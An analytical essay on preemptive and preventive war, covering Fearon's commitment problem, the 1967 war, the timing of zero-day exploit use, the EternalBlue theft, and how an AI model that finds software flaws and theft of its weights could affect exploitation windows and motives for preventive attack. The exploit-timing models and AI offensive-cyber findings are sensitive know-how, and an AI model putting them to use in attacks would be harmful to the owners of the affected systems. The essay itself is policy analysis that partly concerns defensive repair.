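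His caution was justified for silos, whose safety depends on how many warheads the attacker can spare. Aiming two warheads at each of 100 silos takes 200 single-warhead missiles, but only 20 missiles that carry ten warheads each. After both superpowers put several warheads on each missile in the 1970s, American strategists worried about their silos again, though submarines remained hard to find.

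Schelling noted that the usual case for disarmament can reverse once we consider how many weapons would survive an attack. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If a treaty limits each side to 150 missiles, an all-out attack would leave the victim with about 75, too few to deter it. With a limit of 300, about 150 would survive, so the higher limit is safer even though it allows twice as many weapons.

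Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* drew a different lesson from Wohlstetter, that American strength must be overwhelming. But a force large enough to retaliate after any attack may also be large enough to disarm the enemy by striking first, which makes the enemy more afraid of waiting. Schelling's game suggests that a state can benefit from being less able to surprise its opponent, and even from paying to improve the opponent's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

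### Why a fair bargain may not hold

Fearon asks why two states in this position can't simply agree to leave each other alone. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain by threatening to punish any cheating, but that threat doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

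To find out when this problem prevents peace, suppose states A and B dispute a stake worth 1, and A's share under a peaceful bargain is *x*. A wins a war with probability *p*f if it strikes first and *p*s if B strikes first. The war costs them *c*A and *c*B. A will keep the peace only if its share is worth at least as much as a surprise attack, so *x* must be at least *p*f − *c*A. If B attacks first, it wins with probability 1 − *p*s, so B's share, 1 − *x*, must be at least 1 − *p*s − *c*B. No value of *x* meets both conditions if

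*p*f − *p*s > *c*A + *c*B.

Peace therefore fails when A's chance of winning if it strikes first exceeds its chance if B strikes first by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, a gap of 0.3. B's chance is then 0.6 if B strikes first. If war costs each side 0.1, A will insist on at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the stake, and B on at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, more than the whole stake. If war costs each side 0.2, the demands fall to 0.5 and 0.4, and any bargain that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 will hold. The last two rows of the table show the case where A's chance is 0.55 whoever strikes first.

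| A's chance if it strikes first / if B does | Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Nothing (0.10 short) |
| 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

In the first row, both states would still be better off with some peaceful division than with war. If they attacked at the same moment and A's chance of winning was 0.55, A could expect 0.45 and B 0.35. A division of 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B would give each 0.10 more. But either state could do better still by attacking while the other kept to the deal. A could get 0.60 this way and B 0.50, so neither can trust the other to honour the deal.

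Fearon's condition covers only one advantage of attacking, a better chance of winning. If attacking only reduces the losses from war, there are fewer settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting, but the commitment problem doesn't arise. New weapons might also make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemates less likely. Fearon argues that this could make war less likely, because states that care most about survival would find it too risky.

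He doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to rule out every bargain. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently thought it very important to attack first, they didn't conclude that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. A smaller advantage can still contribute to war by leaving less room for agreement, as in the second row of the table. Two states that misjudge each other's resolve may easily reach a deal when 0.40 of the stake is open to bargaining, but fail to when only 0.10 is.

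### How this pressure differs from the preventive motive

Unlike the preventive motive, this pressure doesn't depend on a shift in power. Even if A's chances stayed at 0.7 and 0.4 for decades, neither state could credibly promise not to strike first.

The American atomic monopoly shows that a state can have a motive for preventive attack without having to fear being struck first. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* measures instability by how much more damage each side would suffer if it struck second rather than first. It multiplies the two figures, so the result is zero if either side would lose nothing by striking second. By this measure the monopoly years were stable, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to strike with. Yet the United States had a preventive motive throughout those years.

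A state in decline can have a motive for preventive attack for years without any crisis, whereas preemptive pressure is greatest when an attack seems close. Fearon notes that the European powers had lived at peace before July 1914 with the same military technology. A first-strike advantage alone can't explain why a war starts in one month rather than another, so something has to make an attack seem more likely. In Schelling's game, a threat or a mobilisation might raise the chance of attack from 0.1 to 0.6, which makes attacking better than waiting even though the payoffs haven't changed.

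Better-protected forces can remove the preemptive pressure. If A's weapons could survive an attack, so that its chance of winning after B struck first was 0.65 instead of 0.4, the gap would shrink to 0.05. Bargains would then exist even if each side's losses from war were only 0.1. Better protection wouldn't reassure a state that feared long-term decline. It could even give B a preventive motive to attack while A was still protecting its weapons, because B would soon lose its chance of disarming A.

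### How many wars began this way

Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, defines preemption as striking first against an attack that is under way or very credibly imminent, and considers it uncontroversial. This definition assumes the enemy has already decided to fight, which the state striking first may have no way of knowing.

The political scientist Dan Reiter therefore looked at what attackers believed. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), he coded a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found only three such wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack in June 1967. He also found that the attackers in all three had other motives.

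In *Striking First* (2003), Betts accepts that preemptive wars are extremely rare but questions how justified two of Reiter's cases were. China feared that American troops advancing towards its border would keep going, and Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. In 1914 the great powers' plans relied on rapid mobilisation and attack, so once one began to mobilise, the others felt they had to follow. Betts calls the result a catastrophe caused by mistaken hopes for a short, successful war.

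In *Causes of War*, Van Evera counts seven major wars since 1740 that plausibly grew out of real or perceived advantages in moving first. These are Reiter's three, the War of the Austrian Succession in 1740, Germany's attack on Norway in 1940, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 and 1973. His list is longer partly because it covers more years, and partly because he considers dangers other than fear of an imminent attack. For instance, a state that hopes to surprise its enemy may hide its strength and its grievances, and the enemy may then provoke it without realising the risk.

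*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts the two kinds of war together and puts about 29 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars in this combined category. The share could range from 19 to 33 per cent, depending on the coding rules. If Reiter is right that only three wars were pre-emptive, nearly all the wars in this category must have been preventive.

Reiter argues that preemption is rare mainly because a state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies or support at home. In July 1914, the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg worried that appearing to be the aggressor would weaken Social Democratic support for his policies and turn British opinion against Germany. On the morning of 6 October 1973, the Israeli prime minister Golda Meir expected Egypt and Syria to attack that day, but she refused her chief of staff's request for an air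 strike because she feared losing American help.

Betts puts more weight on uncertainty. Governments can seldom tell whether an enemy that mobilises is planning an attack or merely taking precautions. This uncertainty can frighten a state, but it can also keep it from attacking. In Schelling's game, striking first makes sense only if the chance of an enemy attack passes a threshold, and a government that is unsure what the enemy's preparations mean may never conclude that the chance is that high.

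### Israel's attack in June 1967

The war of June 1967 is the standard example of preemption, and Betts calls it the one actual case that seems clearly right. In mid-May President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula, next to Israel, after a false Soviet report that Israel was massing forces against Syria. He told United Nations peacekeepers to leave. On 22 May he announced that he was closing the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel had said it would treat closing the strait as an act of war. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. On the morning of 5 June Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's air bases and destroyed roughly 300 aircraft, most of them on the ground. Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria within six days.

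Striking first had a clear advantage, because whichever air force caught the other on its runways would control the sky. Betts gives two reasons why Israel could not wait behind its defences. Its territory was so small that an Arab offensive might have cut it apart. It also had to call up its reserves to match the Arab armies, and it could not keep so many people away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse. This economic strain would have given Israel a reason to act soon even if Egypt had no plan to attack.

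Whether an Egyptian attack was imminent is still disputed. Egypt's military command had planned one for 27 May, but Nasser cancelled it after American and Soviet warnings. American intelligence agencies told President Lyndon Johnson in late May that they saw no sign of an imminent Egyptian attack, and that Israel would win if one came. Yitzhak Rabin, who commanded the Israeli forces, said in 1968 that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, a minister in the Israeli government of June 1967, said in 1982 that Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove Egypt was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack Egypt.

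The 1967 war was preemptive by Reiter's test if most of the Israeli cabinet expected an attack, whatever Nasser intended, but by Gray's definition only if Egypt was really about to strike. Betts judges Israel by the evidence it had, and considers the closure of the Strait of Tiran and the Arab leaders' rhetoric as good a warning as states ever get.

On 2 June Nasser told his commanders to expect an Israeli attack within days, but he chose not to strike first because he thought doing so would hurt him diplomatically and might bring in the United States. His restraint is consistent with Van Evera's view that an advantage in moving first may lead one side to attack, but rarely produces the spiral of mutual fear that strategists worried about most.

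### What the small number of cases shows

Reiter's count is good evidence that states can go through many tense crises without attacking out of fear. It is weaker evidence about crises between two nuclear powers whose forces can't survive an attack, because very few have occurred. The superpowers also spent heavily on submarines and silos to protect their weapons, and the count can't show whether this prevented any preemptive wars. Betts writes that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American strategic bombers were on hair-trigger alert, could have turned out like the First World War or worse.

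Counts of preemptive wars also miss wars in which a first-strike advantage mattered because it helped to prevent a settlement. Neither Reiter nor Van Evera lists the war that Japan began against Russia in 1904, for example. Japan had repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russian leaders refused because they thought Japan too weak to dare to fight. The Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan might have changed Russian minds by explaining how it planned to win, but that doing so could have ruined the plan.

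## When should a short-lived capability be used at once, and does theft shorten its life?

Japan's plan of attack in 1904 would have lost much of its value if Russia had learned of it. Some capabilities stay that fragile for as long as a state holds them, such as knowledge of a secret flaw in a rival's software. A government that uses the flaw may lose it, because the rival may notice the intrusion and repair the software. Waiting for a good occasion is also risky, because somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime.

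### When to use a secret flaw

A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) worked out when the holder of such an exploit should use it, adapting a formula on the timing of surprise that Axelrod had published in 1979. A state with a double agent faces much the same choice. It may gain more by saving the agent's best lie for an important battle, but by then the enemy may have discovered him.

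In their analysis, the stakes, *s*, are what the holder would gain by using the flaw this year. The holder knows this year's stakes and how likely high or low stakes are in general, but not when high stakes will come. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the flaw will still work next year if the holder uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the same chance if the holder leaves it alone. A discount factor, *w*, reduces the value of later gains, as in the earlier example of preventive war. *V* is the value of having a working flaw at the start of a year, before the stakes are known.

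Using the flaw now brings *s* at once and leaves the holder with a working flaw next year with probability *S*, so it is worth *s* + *wSV*. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The holder should use the flaw when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means when

*s* ≥ *wV*(*P* − *S*).

The right-hand side is the expected future value lost by using the flaw now. Use lowers the flaw's chance of surviving the year from *P* to *S*, and a surviving flaw would be worth *wV* in today's terms. Axelrod and Iliev don't write the rule in this form, but it follows from their equations.

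*V* itself depends on how patient the holder is. Suppose the holder acts whenever the stakes reach some threshold. Let *q* be the chance of that in a given year and *G* the average stakes when it happens. Then *V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*, and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Suppose the discount factor *w* is 0.9 and the chance *S* that the capability survives being used is 0.2, because the target usually notices an attack and repairs the flaw. If the chance *P* that an unused capability survives the year is 0.9, a holder who waits for a 4 or more acts in half of all years and gains 5 on average each time. The capability's value *V* is then 2.5 / (0.19 + 0.315), or about 4.95, which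 is higher than with any other threshold. If *P* is only 0.5, the best policy is to act on anything except a 1.

| Persistence *P* | Price of using the flaw, *wV*(*P* − *S*) | Lowest roll worth acting on | Chance of acting in a given year | Value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.12 | 4 | 50% | 4.95 |
| 0.7 | 2.01 | 3 | 67% | 4.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 2 | 83% | 4.30 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 4.27 |

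Persistence and stealth both make a flaw more valuable, but persistence favors waiting, because the flaw will probably still be there when the stakes are higher, while stealth favors early use, because the holder can probably use the flaw again. In the last row, the flaw is as likely to survive when used as when left unused, so the holder loses nothing by using it every year.

A few events in international politics matter far more than the rest, which makes patience more valuable. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a holder should wait for a 16 or a 32 when *P* is 0.9, but should act on a 4 when *P* is 0.5. A state that would have saved a flaw for a war may therefore use it in a minor dispute or for routine spying if it no longer expects the flaw to last.

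### How fast do such capabilities expire?

Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, which suggests that victims are often slow to notice. They also cite evidence that, over three years, independent researchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws others had found in Firefox and Chrome, so a secret browser flaw had a persistence close to 1.

A flaw stays usable for a time even after the target detects an attack that uses it. Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that the target must still work out which flaw the attacker used, write a repair and install it. Installing the repair can take the longest. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 per cent of published flaws still had no repair after a month.

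In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that how long a cyber weapon lasts depends on how the attacker gets into the target's system, the payload (the part of the program that does the damage), and the characteristics of both attacker and defender, as well as the type of flaw. He argues that expiry favours great powers. One likely reason is that they can afford to keep replacing weapons that expire. He also suggests that expiry may explain why states have used cyber weapons for damage much less than they have used cyber tools for espionage.

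A general can't build a war plan around a tool that may have stopped working by the day the war starts, even though a short life is supposed to encourage use. A spy agency, however, gains something from access on any ordinary day. Its stakes are roughly the same every year, and Axelrod and Iliev find that a holder with constant stakes should use a flaw as soon and for as long as possible.

Axelrod and Iliev's main example of damage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They put the resulting delay at about six months. Three factors favoured using the worm early. First, its persistence was low because it relied on four zero-day exploits. If each had a 0.9 chance of surviving the year, independently of the others, the chance that all four would survive was only 0.66. Second, its designers had taken great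 care to hide it, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Third, the stakes were high because delaying Iran would be worth much less once it could build a bomb.

Stuxnet fits the rule but is weak evidence for it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth after they knew what had happened. They suggest that Chinese hackers who spied on American companies when the stakes were moderate expected either that their tools would expire soon or that they would escape notice. If persistence and stealth can be estimated after the fact, almost any early use can be made to fit the rule. The rule is more useful for working out what should change when persistence falls.

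The one case that Axelrod and Iliev call a mistake was about trade. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which then controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, materials that electronics and car factories need, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, and other countries then invested in producing rare earths outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used up a highly persistent capability on a minor dispute. That conclusion was premature, because in 2025 China again restricted exports of several rare earths, and some foreign car factories had to stop work for lack of magnets. The targets had only partly fixed a weakness they had known about for fifteen years.

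### What theft does to the life of a flaw

The owner of an exploit can still use it after a thief copies it, so theft shortens the exploit's life only if it leads someone to repair the flaw. The thief may attack so conspicuously that victims notice. The owner may discover the theft and warn the software's maker, because it would rather lose the tool than face it. If the thief is the rival the owner meant to use the exploit against, that rival can repair its own computers. A thief who uses the exploit quietly against third countries may not shorten its life.

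Suppose the holder in the die example, with *P* at 0.9 and *S* at 0.2, now expects a 10 per cent chance each year that a theft will lead to the flaw's repair. This risk is the same whether or not the holder has used the flaw, so *P* falls to 0.81 and *S* to 0.18. The holder should then act on a roll of 3 or more instead of waiting for at least a 4. If the chance is 40 per cent, *P* falls to 0.54 and *S* to 0.12, the holder should act on a 2 or more, and the flaw's value falls from 4.95 to about 4.0. Expected theft therefore creates pressure to act early in this example, and even a fairly small chance of it changes the decision.

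The best-known theft of this kind involved EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency built to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. The agency had used it for years by August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had the agency's hacking tools and began to publish some of them. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June another program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue, and the two governments attributed that attack to the Russian military.

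Theft ended EternalBlue's secrecy because it led the agency to warn Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the thieves published the tool. But the tool still worked on computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. WannaCry struck two months after the patch was released, and NotPetya more than three. The agency's exploitation window closed in March 2017, but the months that followed were the best ones for attackers who didn't mind being noticed.

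A flaw can stay unrepaired for much longer if whoever copies the tool uses it quietly. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used variants of the same agency's tools since March 2016, about a year before Microsoft repaired one of the flaws they relied on. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after watching an American attack. If so, the group was able to copy the tools without a break-in because the agency had used them.

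After WannaCry, Microsoft's president compared the leak of the exploit behind it to a theft of Tomahawk missiles. Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons* objects that a software maker can repair the flaw behind a stolen exploit, and that a thief can pass the exploit on instantly in a text file. Both differences affect when an exploit should be used. One repair, once people install it, disables every copy of the exploit, including the owner's, whereas the theft of one missile doesn't disable the others.

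EternalBlue shows how an actual theft affects a tool's life. There is no public sign that the NSA expected to lose EternalBlue during the years it used it, so the case doesn't show that expecting theft makes a government hurry.

### An AI system that finds flaws

Until recently, persistence was high because finding a subtle flaw took a skilled person a long time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose system unusually good at finding such flaws. Anthropic's own staff reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when asked. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and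 several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

Anyone who had been keeping the OpenBSD flaw in reserve would have had reason to put its persistence close to 1, because it had lasted 27 years. But during those years only people and simpler programs were looking for such flaws.

Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier systems at turning flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested it on Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already repaired. It built a working exploit 181 times, whereas the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out the sandbox, an additional layer of protection that would confine an attacker in the real browser.

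In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. The Firefox result, however, concerns exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, also from Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the ability to build exploits as a main reason for not releasing the model to the public.

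Outside testing supports the claim of a large step forward. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, when no model could complete any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulated network in three of ten.

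The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The tests also don't measure stealth, which is one of the two things that determine whether a flaw is worth saving. They suggest that a state with such a model could break into more places, but not that it could stay hidden there.

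### Did the head start go to repair or to attack?

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It first gave the model to large technology companies and other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that by August customers could have a successor, Mythos 5, scan their software and could receive the results without access to the model.

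The defenders found flaws much faster than they could repair them. In an update of 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, but the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

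The gap had grown by November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public ledger. The programme had produced 37,966 findings, and the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed. Another 4,866 were with maintainers but not yet marked as fixed.

Those numbers make repair look slower than it is. Anthropic (2026) explains that its largest total counts every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, and that the dashboard covers only open-source software. Many of these suspected flaws turn out not to be real. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 publicly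 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger probably misses some repairs. Even so, thousands of reported flaws were still open seven months after the programme began.

Anthropic describes the programme as defensive, but its announcements also mention talks with American officials about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". If a government had used the model in an attack, Anthropic would probably not announce it. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This suggests that ordinary criminals made little use of them, but a skilled spy agency would leave little evidence. The disclosed use of the head start was therefore to repair flaws, and it is unknown how much of it, if any, was used for attack.

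Attackers were also using AI by then. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google had confirmed the first case of real attackers using a zero-day exploit developed with AI.

### What a stolen copy would do to the leader's flaws

Suppose the leader's intelligence agencies use a system like Mythos to collect flaws in software that the rival depends on. If the rival steals the weights, it doesn't get the list of flaws, but it can run its copy on the same software and may find mostly the same flaws.

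Some evidence suggests that two users of the same model would find many of the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues pointed each copy of Mythos Preview at a different file, partly because the copies might otherwise have found the same bug hundreds of times. Anthropic marked about 1,650 entries in its ledger as duplicates of its other findings. Human researchers working separately overlapped far less in the browser figures that Axelrod and Iliev cite. A rival with the same system could therefore find many of the flaws the leader is keeping secret and repair them on its own networks, without attacking anyone.

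A thief who stole the model's weights would still need time to find and repair the flaws the leader could exploit. Searching takes chips, and Glasswing's record suggests that repairing flaws takes even longer than finding them. The flaws the leader knows about would probably stop working over months, with those in unimportant systems lasting longest. A thief who stole the leader's list of flaws instead could skip the search and start repairing at once, so losing the list may shorten the leader's window for exploitation more than losing the weights would.

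Even without a theft, the flaws would eventually stop being usable. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that as more effort went into finding flaws, each one would stay usable for less time and holders would use them sooner. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If the rival steals such a model, the flaws are repaired sooner, but only by as much time as the theft shortens the rival's wait for a comparable model of its own.

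Losing any one flaw also does less harm when new ones are easy to find. Suppose the leader can replace a lost flaw within a year using resources worth *k*, measured in the same units as the stakes, and *k* is less than *V*. Then using a flaw risks only *k*, and the rule becomes *s* ≥ *wk*(*P* − *S*). With *P* at 0.9, *S* at 0.2 and *k* at 1, the stakes needed to justify using a flaw fall from 3.12 to 0.63, so the leader acts on every roll of the die. It acts because it can find more flaws, not because it faces a deadline. Smeets's great powers are similarly better able to absorb the expiry of their cyber weapons.

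The leader would feel the most pressure to act early if it had many flaws to exploit now and expected replacements to become scarce, for example because the rival was about to steal its model and repair every flaw the model could find. Those repairs would shorten the life of the leader's current flaws and reduce the supply of new ones.

### Capabilities that last

Most AI capabilities keep working after other people learn of them. A system that speeds up research, designs better chips or writes software will work just as well for the leader after a rival steals a copy, because the rival can't repair anything that would make the leader's copy slower. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such a capability is as likely to survive if it is used (*S*) as if it isn't (*P*), so using it now loses nothing. The leader should use it from the first day onward, whether or not it expects a theft.

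When a rival steals a system of this kind, the leader loses its position as the only one to have it. If both sides' research becomes five times faster, the leader's laboratories produce as much as before the theft, but the speed-up no longer widens its lead. This loss is relative, like the losses of power that create a preventive motive. Treating it as a closing exploitation window leads to bad advice, because a system that speeds up research has no single best moment of use that the leader could miss. Its benefits build up over time, and how soon they become an advantage over the rival depends on the leader's conversion time.

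A capability expires if its targets can adapt to it, whether or not it involves AI. China's control of rare earths rested on mines and refineries, and it weakened to the extent that customers found other suppliers. An AI system's skill at finding software flaws outlasts the usefulness of any one flaw, because it remains useful for as long as programmers keep writing faulty software. Axelrod and Iliev thought the supply of flaws would never run out, because every new version of a program brings new ones. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win eventually, by having AI check software before anyone uses it. If they are right, the skill will gradually become less useful for attack but remain useful for defence.

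One theft can take both short-lived and lasting capabilities. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to exploit software, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same weights can therefore be used to find flaws, write programs and help with research. A leader that expects the weights to be stolen may have good reason to use particular exploits soon, but that reason doesn't apply to the system's other capabilities.

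## Does expected theft give the leader a reason to attack its rival?

A leader that expects to lose relative power through theft could have a motive for a preventive attack on its rival. No state is known to have attacked another to protect a lead in AI, so predictions of what a leader would do rest on theory, the history of older technologies and exercises with invented crises.

### Why a monopoly might tempt its holder to attack

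The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash suppose that rapid progress continues and ask whether states would go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. They don't try to settle whether companies can build AGI.

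In Burdette and Demelash's framework, the risk of a preventive attack depends on four variables: what shift in the balance of power a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what the state would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Levy's conditions for a preventive motive overlap considerably with these. But Burdette and Demelash compare different ways of attacking, so in their framework a state that would never start a war might still find sabotage worthwhile.

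They applied the framework to three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks rather than wars.

The four variables suggest some reasons why the state in front is the more likely attacker, even though the state behind has more to fear. A state that has AGI can see what its system does and estimate what a copy would do for the rival, whereas a state without AGI has to act on a forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers with no experience of far more capable AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The state in front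 would also be attacking a weaker opponent, perhaps with AGI to help plan the attack and defend against retaliation, while the state behind would be attacking an opponent that was growing stronger every month.

War is unlikely in either case, in large part because of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training an AI system and running a stolen one both look like ordinary business.

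Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, points out that experts who convince a government that AI will be immensely powerful may also make that government more willing to attack.

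A leader that expects theft doesn't meet all of these conditions, because it doesn't expect its advantage to last. To meet them, it would have to believe that an attack could make the advantage last, which assumes much more than that AGI is powerful.

In a second RAND paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Karl Mueller considers what a state would do if it had developed AGI and then faced a challenge to its new dominance. He classifies the possible responses and uses the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to work out what would lead a government to attack. He thinks uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, because leaders could imagine the worst, but might also discourage them from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they couldn't judge. He concludes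 that the periods just before and just after AGI appears could both be dangerous.

In at least one historical case, groups attacked their rivals to keep a monopoly on a weapon. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) discusses the Musket Wars among the Maori tribes of New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, when tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the attacks were preventive, since any tribe on the coast could get muskets from the next European ship that landed there. The comparison with AI is limited, because a tribe with muskets could hope to eliminate its rival, and the rival had no nuclear weapons.

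Bas and Coe also built a mathematical model in which one state has a new weapon and another may acquire it at any time, through research or espionage. War is more likely when the resulting shift in power would be large, probable and lasting. Because neither side knows when the second state will succeed, the first acts on the shift it expects, and may start a war to prevent one that would never have happened. Based on the model, Bas and Coe suggest that the United States held back in the late 1940s partly because it wrongly expected the Soviet Union to take a long time to copy the bomb. If they are right, American leaders who knew about the Soviet spies would have had a stronger reason for a preventive attack.

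### Would theft leave the leader equal or behind?

Bas and Coe's model implies that expecting theft strengthens the preventive motive, because theft makes a shift in power more likely. The strength of this effect depends on how large and lasting the shift would be. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would overtake them, but a stolen copy only brings the rival up to the level of the stolen model, which would leave the AI leader roughly equal to its rival. The United States and China would then be in a position like the one they were in before either had a large lead in AI, when each could already do the other terrible damage.

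The leader may still fear falling back to equality. Its government may come to see its lead as normal and, like the people in the research that Levy cited, take great risks to avoid losing it. But an equal can refuse most demands, so the leader has less to fear from peace after a theft than a state that expects to be dominated does.

Theft could leave the leader behind if the rival can do more with the same model. The rival might have more chips, more factories or a greater willingness to put AI to work. China is short of the best chips, so the United States could run more copies of the model, but China manufactures far more goods. James Fearon writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the most important military effects of AGI may depend on which country works out how to use it to make its defence industry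 much more productive. He thinks this would depend more on a country's society and government than on its AI.

Mueller describes in the same volume how China might exploit such an advantage. Chinese leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, prioritize espionage and expect to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that the American government could control a system built by a private company. If the rival did gain more from the technology than the leader that developed it, the leader's motive for preventive attack would be much stronger than if the two ended up equal.

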